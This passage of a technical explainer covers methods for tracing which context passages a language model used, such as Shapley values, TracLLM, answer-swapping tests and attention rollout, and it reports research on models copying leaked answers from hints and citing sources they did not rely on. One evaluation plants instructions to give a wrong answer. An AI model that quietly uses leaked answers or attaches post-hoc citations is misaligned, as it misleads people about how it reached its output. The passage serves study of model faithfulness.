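| ContextCite | Chosen by the user | 32 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite | Chosen by the user | 100 | 0.80 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 1,024 | 0.80 |

Leave-one-out would find the single most important document every time because it measures this directly. It does worse with pairs because it never removes two documents together.

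### Two copies of the leaked answer

Suppose the leaked answer appears twice in the prompt, once in the metadata and once in an email. The probability of C is 0.85 with both copies, 0.83 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither.

Leave-one-out gives each copy 0.85 − 0.83 = 0.02. An investigator who looked only at these scores would probably dismiss both passages, although removing them together lowers the probability by 0.65. For the Shapley value there are two orders to average. A copy that arrives first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.83, and one that arrives second raises it from 0.83 to 0.85:

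$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.83 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.85 - 0.83) = 0.325$$

The two shares add up to 0.65, the full effect. ContextCite also finds both copies. An ordinary linear fit to the four cases gives each copy a weight of 1.56 in log-odds. But a linear model cannot represent a second copy that adds almost nothing, so the fit predicts probabilities of 0.34 with no copies, 0.71 with one and 0.92 with two.

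Extra copies dilute these scores too. With five interchangeable copies and the same total effect, each would have a Shapley value of 0.13. In ContextCite's random deletions, a given copy would make a large difference only when the other four were all absent, which happens in one subset out of sixteen. A passage can therefore score low because it has little effect or because its content is duplicated elsewhere. Deleting passages with the same content as a group, including paraphrases, can address this. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) also uses similarity between documents, but to reach a given accuracy with fewer runs.

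In practice, duplicate passages may not get equal credit. Nematov and colleagues gave a model two near-identical statements about greetings in an invented town, and whichever came first scored higher. They call this position bias, but in their example the model's answer also followed the wording of the first statement, and the score measured the probability of that exact answer. The higher score may correctly reflect which statement the model used.

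### Searching long prompts

Agents' contexts often contain hundreds of passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs by searching in groups. To find the $K$ most influential passages, it divides the context into at most $2K$ groups and scores each group, for instance with Shapley values. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. If Shapley scoring uses $e$ random orders, the number of runs for $n$ passages grows as $K \cdot e \cdot \log n$, compared with $e \cdot n$ for scoring every passage separately.

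TracLLM also changes the scores by averaging only the largest rises, such as the top fifth, on the grounds that a passage's effect often shows in only a few orders. It can score passages with several methods and keep the highest result. These changes help it find influential passages, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. In the two-copy example, averaging the top fifth would give each copy 0.63, for a sum of 1.26.

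To test the method, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. They cut the documents into 100-word passages, had each method pick out passages, and measured what share of those contained the instruction. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the documents came from three datasets of encyclopedia paragraphs, stories and meeting transcripts.

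| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Leave-one-out failed for the reason the two-copy example suggests. The method in the fourth row simply puts one passage at a time in the prompt and records the probability of the response. It nearly tied with TracLLM, and on MuSiQue it took about 4 seconds per case, compared with 404 for TracLLM. It worked well because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself to produce the response.

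Testing passages one at a time fails when the answer depends on two of them. For example, an answer key might list C for question 17, while a separate email identifies which question is number 17. Methods that account for combinations of passages can handle such pairs better, but not perfectly. Nematov and colleagues built 20 such cases and found that every method they tested gave most of the credit to the passage with the final answer and too little to the one that connected it to the question.

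### Needed and actually used

Now suppose the metadata contains the only copy of the leaked answer, C, and the model can also solve the question without it. In the recorded run, the model read the letter from the metadata and wrote a justification for it. Removing the metadata leaves the probability of C at 0.90, because the model then solves the question and reaches the same answer.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this problem with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks strike together and either would have been enough to break it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, philosophers call this preemption. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet few people would conclude that her throw played no part. *On Preemption and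 Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes, in standard usage, as contributing to an effect without being necessary for it.

A model that copies a letter it could have worked out resembles the preemption case. The model did not need the metadata, since it would have given the same answer without it, but it did use the metadata, because the content helped produce the answer in that run. Reliance, as defined by a pair of runs, concerns only whether the model needed the passage. That definition suits someone who wants to know whether a model could have passed a test without the answer key, but someone enforcing a rule against consulting a document needs to know whether the model used it.

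Shapley values and random deletions can handle duplicate passages because some of the edited prompts lack the other copy. They don't help when the model can produce the answer without any of the passages, because editing the prompt doesn't remove that ability. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds the responsible passages if the output appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. Neither condition holds if the model gives the same answer with none of them present.

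Complete redundancy may be less common than partial redundancy. Mueller, writing about components inside a model, notes that causes in a neural network often add together, so each has a measurable effect. A leaked answer might likewise raise the probability of C from 0.90 to 0.97, a rise that could easily go unnoticed in a few sampled answers.

### Replacing the leaked answer

Mueller recommends inserting a possible cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. For a leaked answer, a similar test is to change the letter. If the metadata lists B instead of C and the model now answers B, the model followed the metadata over the answer it would have reached alone. Deleting the leaked answer can't show this when the model would have reached C alone, because it would still answer C after the deletion, whether or not it had used the leak before.

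Suppose the model answered C when the metadata gave C. The two edits then have four main combinations of results:

| Metadata deleted | Metadata changed to B | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Not C | B | The model needed the metadata and follows what it gives |
| C | B | The model did not need it, but it can determine the answer |
| Not C | Not B | The model needed it, but does not accept every answer from it |
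| C | C | Neither edit shows any influence |

The second row is the useful one for the hard case, but it isn't proof. A model might solve the question first, compare its answer with the metadata, and switch to the metadata's answer only when the two differ. Such a model would have reached C on its own with the original prompt.

The fourth row can also mislead, because a model may copy a letter that looks right and reject one that looks wrong. In the July 2026 replication of the hint experiments, newer Claude models were less likely than older ones to follow hints, particularly wrong ones. Replacing a correct leaked answer with an incorrect one could therefore understate how much such a model uses correct answers. A plausible wrong option is a better replacement than an absurd one because the model is less likely to reject it.

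In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set a condition for faithful citations that involves the same difficulty. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in another way, such as from memory. In the second case the output stays the same, so only evidence about the model's internal workings could show whether the model switched to memory or the document never affected the statement.

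### Influence and support

A cited source can support a statement without having influenced it, so citations don't reliably show which passages a model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a source can also influence a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a document and says something false as a result.

Wallat and colleagues propose that a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model produces an answer from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit.

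Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites documents that it did not use to produce a statement. They gave questions and retrieved documents to Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer had trained to cite sources. They then appended short phrases from its cited statements, usually two to four tokens, to other documents and asked the questions again. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases when that document was not among the relevant ones. The figure was 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. In this procedure, Command R+ writes an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which may encourage this behaviour.

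*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

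When the researchers planted words in retrieved but uncited passages, the citation moved for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate was zero because removing the words restored the original prompt exactly. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere, the rate was 79% to 90% when a citation anywhere counted. The control rate was 100%, so those high rates reflected only how the researchers had selected the passages. When the citation had to be attached to the same claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

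Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web-based set.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the citation can move for a legitimate reason. The planted words are in the passage, and the model is instructed to answer from the passages, so it may be citing a place where those words appear. The test also doesn't establish what produced the original answer. The model may have used the Ledger article in the first run and cited it for that reason. To find out whether the answer depended on the article, one would have to remove the article and see whether the answer changed, and a model that learned who played the Joker in training would probably give the same answer.

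The experiments show that citations can depend on matching words rather than on the source of the answer. A model that got answer C from leaked metadata could cite a textbook passage that supports C, and the citation would pass every check of whether it was correct.

### Objections to edited prompts

An edited prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the model's output on such a prompt can differ from what it would have been if training had included similar inputs. The explanation then partly reflects how the model happens to handle unusual inputs. This is a serious concern when a method fills gaps with special tokens or deletes half the sentences in a document, leaving pronouns that refer to nothing. The concern is weaker when the removed text is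 stray metadata that leaks the answer, because a question without such metadata is more ordinary than one with it.

Developers can also train a model to handle missing input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which was trained to reconstruct text with random tokens hidden. The model therefore learned to represent the absence of information at a position. This answers the objection for Steerling-8B, but not for models trained without such gaps.

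Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it. The change is tiny for a line of metadata, but removing a long document could improve a model's answers just by shortening the prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the added material was whitespace or when the model could not attend to it.

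*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that the type of filler greatly affects accuracy. When asked to retrieve a four-digit code from a context of up to 32,000 tokens with neutral text as filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu blocked attention to the filler but kept the token positions the same, accuracy at the longest length fell to about half. On MMLU exam questions, adding 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

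The best replacement for a long passage is therefore probably neutral text of the same length. Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The results also suggest that an investigator who changes a leaked answer should change every copy together. Filler statements that gave a different code for the same item hurt retrieval far more than other text did. If the investigator changes only some copies, the result will reflect how the model resolves a contradiction.

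Sampling noise can hide small effects. To distinguish 0.85 from 0.83 by two standard errors, an investigator would need about 2,700 sampled answers to each prompt. In a search over 200 passages, a few passages that have no effect will also appear influential by chance, so the investigator should test the top candidates again with new samples. Pooling many questions gives more precision, but answers to the same question are not independent. One question in Khan and Bhuyan's data could supply up to seven claims, so they resampled whole questions when calculating their margins of error. They could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

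An average over many questions is also weak evidence about any particular answer. If deleting leaked answers lowers accuracy by 10 points across a test, the model may have needed them on a tenth of the questions, or it may have become slightly less reliable on all of them. To investigate one answer, the investigator can repeat the comparison on that question alone. A large difference makes it likely that the passage mattered in the recorded run, as the 76% lower limit in the metadata example shows. If there is no difference, the model may have ignored the passage or copied an answer it could have found without it.

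## Reading attention weights directly

Attention weights seem useful for telling whether a model copied a leaked answer or ignored it, because they come from the original run, which included the leak. Anyone with the model can list how much attention each head at each later position gave to the leaked text.

The best argument for reading attention weights directly is that attention is the only channel between positions in a standard transformer, so a passage that no later position attends to, in any head of any layer, can't affect the answer. Finding no such attention would be stronger evidence that the model didn't use the passage than an unchanged answer after deleting it, because it would also rule out the possibility that the model copied the answer from the passage.

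In practice the softmax never gives a position exactly zero, so the question becomes how small a weight has to be. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive a limit on how strongly a small change at position $i$ can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

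Each path is a chain of positions from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on a step, summed over heads, with an allowance for staying at the same position. $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change. Small weights on every path limit the influence, but the limit is loose. If $C$ were 1.5 in a model with 32 layers, $C^L$ would be about 430,000. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although a passage can change where later heads attend. So tiny weights make influence unlikely but don't rule it out.

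*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a newer design in which three of every four attention layers carry information forward in a fixed-size recurrent state, and only the fourth compares positions across the whole text. In such a model, the fourth layer's weights could fail to show the use of a passage whose content had travelled through the recurrent state.

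Even in a standard transformer, a head can attend to a passage without the passage making any difference to the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, its mention in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it used the word anyway. These figures are averages over heads and layers, and they were too similar to show whether the instruction had worked, though a few heads might still have behaved differently.

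### The 2019 debate

Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly using small text classifiers. A typical model had a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Each word had one weight, and many papers displayed the weights as a heat map meant to show which words mattered.

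Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the heat maps were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with one from leave-one-out, which is the previous section's deletion test applied to single words, and one from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The table gives averages for some of their datasets, with a range where they reported each class separately.

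| Dataset | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients in the LSTM. They agreed much better in a simpler model that processed each word on its own before the attention layer, and their correlation with leave-one-out was also higher there, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words add noise to this kind of correlation, but noise doesn't explain why the correlations were so much higher in the simpler model. Leave-one-out and gradients also agreed with each other more than either did with attention on every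 dataset except one.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a later objection to the whole comparison. Neely and colleagues argued in 2021 that a test of agreement assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of methods. The objection has less force when the question is whether the model relied on a word, because leave-one-out directly measures what happens when that word is missing. But leave-one-out underrates repeated content, and film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so it may account for some of the disagreement in the table.

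For their other test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They constructed weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance. Records of patients whom the model had identified as diabetic were a notable exception. A few telltale words probably decided those cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

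Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the more modest claim that the weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. In models that attended to sentences, it changed for about 9% of questions from Yahoo Answers and about 14% of IMDB reviews. Zeroing a randomly chosen sentence's weight instead changed the category for about 2% of the Yahoo questions. The most attended sentence mattered more than a random one, but removing it seldom changed the category, partly because several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

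Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time until the model's predicted category changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took more removals than going by gradients. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, gradients took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

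In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the weights. A model's attention weights are computed by parts that were trained together, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without using those parts. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so many different weightings could be expected to give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

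Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the models needed attention. When they fixed every attention weight at the same value, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets, which include the hockey and baseball posts, arguing that attention can't explain a prediction that can be made without it. Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts, so those correlations are little evidence about attention in models that need it.

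Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. This was harder than inventing weights for each text separately, but still possible. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. The imitators' weights were usually less useful for guiding a simple model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with fixed weights from the original, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with fixed weights from an imitator.

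Learned attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that a model relied on the words with high weights for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone looking to attention for a single faithful explanation.

### What carries over to current models

Several of these objections are specific to the models of the time. A classifier with two outputs can reach the same prediction from many weightings, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens (though a multiple-choice question reduces these to four). Removing attention altogether would also break a language model, even if removing a particular head would not. Nor does a language model have a single set of weights to shuffle. Changing one head in an early layer alters the queries and keys of every layer above it, so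 word vectors and weights can no longer be cleanly separated. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently.

The problem with encoders carries over to transformers. Both critical papers found that attention was most informative when each vector held a single word, which in a transformer is true only in the first layer. Researchers can still compare attention weights with the effects of deletion, but the results vary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that summed attention weights predicted these effects well for one language model and poorly for another.

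What the 2019 experiments mostly lacked was an account of why weight and influence come apart. Later work on transformers supplies much of it.

### Large weights on short vectors

A head that attends strongly to a token may still copy little from it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposes measuring the contribution of position $j$ as the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head would copy from that position.

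Suppose a head gives weight 0.7 to a bracket in the metadata, whose $f(x_j)$ has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a word in the question, whose $f(x_j)$ has length 2. The bracket contributes a vector of length 0.07, and the word contributes one of length 0.2, almost three times as long.

The bracket still affects the head's output. If someone deleted it and the head's other scores stayed the same, the softmax would share out its 0.7 among the remaining positions. The word's weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and its contribution from 0.2 to 0.67. A token can thus influence a head by taking up attention, without passing on any content. A test that deleted the metadata would therefore show an effect even though the model had learned nothing from it. Changing the leaked letter and leaving the brackets in place avoids this problem.

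Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. In the head with the most variation, vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Commas, full stops and BERT's special separator token received large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also tended to have short vectors, but their weights were not systematically lower.

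Attention on a passage's content words may thus be less misleading than attention on its punctuation. This matters for metadata, much of which consists of tags and brackets. However, BERT isn't a text generator, and the same figures may not hold for a current model.

The correction seems to improve results where they can be checked against an independent answer. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the source words that attention picked out in a German-to-English translation model with alignments that people had marked. Using vector lengths gave closer matches than using weights alone. But length ignores direction, so it doesn't show when two long contributions cancel, and a long vector may carry something that no later layer uses.

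### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. In text-generating models, the sink is usually the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this token.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. These made up 99% of heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. The share for LLaMA3-8B was still 91% on random tokens, so the attention sink doesn't require meaningful text. The first token's value vector was also much shorter than other tokens' value vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists similar behaviour in vision models, multimodal models and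 mixture-of-experts models.

Gu and colleagues attribute attention sinks at least partly to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something, and a token with a short value vector is harmless because it adds little to the head's output. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks appeared. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and copies a long vector. Otherwise, it attends to the first token and copies very little.

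A sink makes the attention shares of all other passages look small. If the first token takes 80% of the attention and the metadata takes 2%, the metadata has a tenth of the remainder, which could be a lot for one line in a long prompt. Conversely, a passage at the very start of the prompt may get a large share regardless of its content. Gu and colleagues also cite work that found sinks at varying positions on other words with little meaning, so a token inside a leaked passage could be a sink. An investigator can test for this by replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length. If the attention to that position stays the same, it didn't depend on the leaked content.

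Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports two interpretations, that the sink is a null position and that the model stores information there to use later. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that the short vectors at sinks still have a consistent structure, and that turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's direction improved performance, which suggests that short vectors are not always redundant.

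For a leaked answer, the sink's position settles part of this dispute. A text-generating model computes each position only from that position and earlier ones. The first token's vector is therefore the same whatever follows it, so it can't store the content of a later passage, though a sink after the passage could.

Some recent models add a gate that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing, which removes the need for a sink. The gate is also another factor to check, because it could suppress the output of a head that gives a passage a high weight and copies a vector with a large norm from it.

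### Positions that hold other positions' content

An attention plot labels each position with its input token, but after the first layer, the vector at that position also contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions. Suppose the metadata comes after the question in the prompt. By the middle layers, the vector at the metadata's closing tag may contain a summary of the question, and a head that attends to the tag may be reading that summary. The plot would then show attention to the metadata even though the head was using information from the question.

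Metadata tokens can contain information about the question only if they come after it. If they come before it, the words of the question can act as relay tokens, so attention to those words may be picking up the leaked letter.

Serrano and Smith's results show how much this mixing matters. They had to remove far fewer vectors to change a prediction when the encoder combined each word only with its near neighbours than when a recurrent encoder covered the whole text, and fewer still when there was no encoder. The recurrent encoder had apparently spread the evidence over so many positions that removing a few had little effect. Methods that combine attention across layers try to trace this mixing back to the original tokens.

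### Planted features

Nobody in the 2019 debate knew which words the models had really used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making only certain words useful for predicting a label. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in a review could predict its label, so a model that did much better than chance had to be using the articles.

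The model, an LSTM with one attention layer, was right more than 97% of the time. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. Someone reading the heat maps would have had little reason to suspect that the articles mattered to the model's answers.

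In a harder version, the articles were informative in only one half of each review. In the other half, all the articles were the same word, chosen at random. When the first half was informative, the first model that Zhou and colleagues trained put all its attention on the informative articles, as a faithful explanation should. Further training runs gave equally accurate models without that pattern, so a single convincing heat map can be an accident of one training run. Across the runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the second half was informative, they received 12.0%, about as much as the uninformative articles.

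Mixing probably explains most of this. Once the LSTM had carried the identity of one article along the review, the attention layer could get it from almost any position, so favoring the articles themselves gave no advantage. Leave-one-out would probably have failed too, because deleting one article from a review leaves many others. The task was still possible, though. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone, and nearly all of these found the articles almost perfectly.

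The experiment has the same logic as planting a hint for a question the model can't answer alone, but it doesn't show how well attention would work as evidence in a transformer with many layers. Training can also make a model show little attention to a token it uses, as Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated in 2019.

### A current inference from attention to use

Researchers still infer from attention that a model used a passage. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) train language models on mathematics problems with three linked parts. During training, the prompt for the third part can include worked solutions to the first two as hints. In an appendix, Tu and colleagues measure how attention divides among the sections of the prompt and conclude that the pattern is mechanistic evidence that the model integrates the hints into its reasoning. These hints are legitimate help, but an inference from attention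 that a model used leaked answers would have the same form.

As the hints became fuller, the share of attention on the problem statement fell from 0.65 to 0.25, and the share on the target question fell from 0.34 to 0.07. Tu and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting its reliance to the hints. But the shares seem to add up to 1, so any added text that receives attention must reduce the others. If both low figures come from the same kind of prompt, the hints received the remaining 0.68. If this had reduced the two original shares proportionally, they would have fallen to 0.21 for the problem statement and 0.11 for the question. The actual share was somewhat higher for the problem statement and lower for the question. Dilution alone would therefore produce most of the fall, and the small remainder could reflect relevance, length or position in the prompt.

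They also observed that when a prompt included a hint for only the first part, the model attended only to that hint's sections, and likewise for the second. They take this to confirm that the model identifies relevant hints, but the other hint was not in those prompts, so it could not have received any attention.

In one comparison, correct expert solutions raised accuracy more than solutions written by another model, which were sometimes wrong, but received less attention. The sections for the first hint received 0.41 of the attention with the expert solutions and 0.59 with the other model's solutions. If attention measured how well the model used a hint, the expert solutions should have received more.

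Tu and colleagues also plot the attention on each token for two examples. They average over the last eight layers, all heads and all generated tokens, then rescale so that the most attended token has a value of 1.0. In the example with faulty hints, the peak is on the text of the second sub-question, and they call this failed use of the hint. In the example with correct hints, the peak is inside the first solution. The rescaling guarantees a peak of 1.0 in every plot, however evenly the model spread its attention. Two examples are also too few to show that the location of the peak is related to the outcome.

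The hints very probably did matter, but the better evidence is the ordinary comparison of accuracy with and without them. Among eight models that had received none of this training, adding the first part's solution raised accuracy on the third part by 2.8 to 13.8 percentage points, and adding the second part's solution raised it by 0.7 to 17.4 points.

The paper already includes a control that could test the attention claim. In some of the training experiments, Tu and colleagues paired each problem with hints from a different problem, which kept the format and amount of text the same but made the hints irrelevant. Models trained this way did no better, on the whole, than models trained without hints. Tu and colleagues report no attention figures for these mismatched hints. If mismatched hints of equal length received about the same share of attention as the correct ones, the original shares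 would reflect the presence of text in that part of the prompt. A much smaller share would show that the model attends selectively to relevant material, which the present figures don't show, but it would still be evidence only of where the model attends.

To test whether the model used the hint rather than only read it, one could change an intermediate result in the hint and see whether the final answer changes accordingly. Comparing attention weights between runs that followed the altered result and runs that did not would then show whether the weights distinguish the two groups. *Semantic Gravity Wells* allowed a similar comparison, and the weights did not distinguish the groups there.

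## Combining attention across layers

Information from a passage can reach the answer position through an intermediate token, in which case no single layer's attention weights show the whole path. Suppose a line of metadata gives the answer as C and a separator token follows it. In layer 1, a head at the separator attends to the metadata. In layer 2, a head at the answer position attends to the separator.

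### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to combine the layers, called attention rollout. For each layer, average the attention weights of all heads into one matrix $W$. Mix that matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward. Then multiply the results from the last layer down to the first:

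$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry of $\tilde{A}$ for the answer position and the passage multiplies the weights along each route between them and adds up the routes. Here is a two-layer case in which the passage takes up one position:

| Layer and reading position | Attention weights | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, separator | Passage 0.8, itself 0.2 | Passage 0.4, itself 0.6 |
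| Layer 1, answer position | Itself 1 | Itself 1 |
| Layer 2, answer position | Separator 0.9, itself 0.1 | Separator 0.45, itself 0.55 |

Rollout gives the passage a score of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, although the answer position does not attend to it directly. The separator gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the answer position gets 0.55, so the scores add up to 1.

Now suppose that the layer 1 head copies a vector of zeros from the passage, and that its attention weights don't depend on which letter the passage contains. Changing C to B then can't affect the answer, but rollout still assigns the passage 0.18 because it uses only attention weights.

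The size of the score also depends on the assumption that the attention and identity matrices are mixed equally. With no identity matrix, the passage would get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the identity matrix made up nine tenths of the mixture, the passage would get 0.09 × 0.08, or about 0.007. Averaging the heads can also hide a route. If one head out of 32 gives the passage a weight of 0.8 and the others give it none, the average is 0.025.

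Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for final-layer attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a DistilBERT model that classified sentiment. There they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlation was 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout.

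Rollout also gave high scores to words that favored the wrong answer. In a sentence about an "article" on some "systems", the model correctly treated the singular "article" as the verb's subject, but rollout scored both nouns fairly high. A leaked answer that the model considered and rejected could likewise get a high score.

In these models, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, whereas in text-generating models it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour early tokens in text-generating models and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Attention sinks make the problem worse. In a 32-layer model where every position gave 80% of its attention to the first token, rollout would assign less than a ten-millionth of the total to all other tokens combined. The ranking of those tokens might still be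 informative, but the size of a passage's score would mean very little.

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats each mixed weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A passage's score is the most that could flow between it and the answer position. A route can carry no more than the smallest capacity along it, so the passage in the two-layer case gets 0.4 instead of 0.18. The scores no longer add up to 1, because each token's score is calculated separately and can reuse the same capacity.

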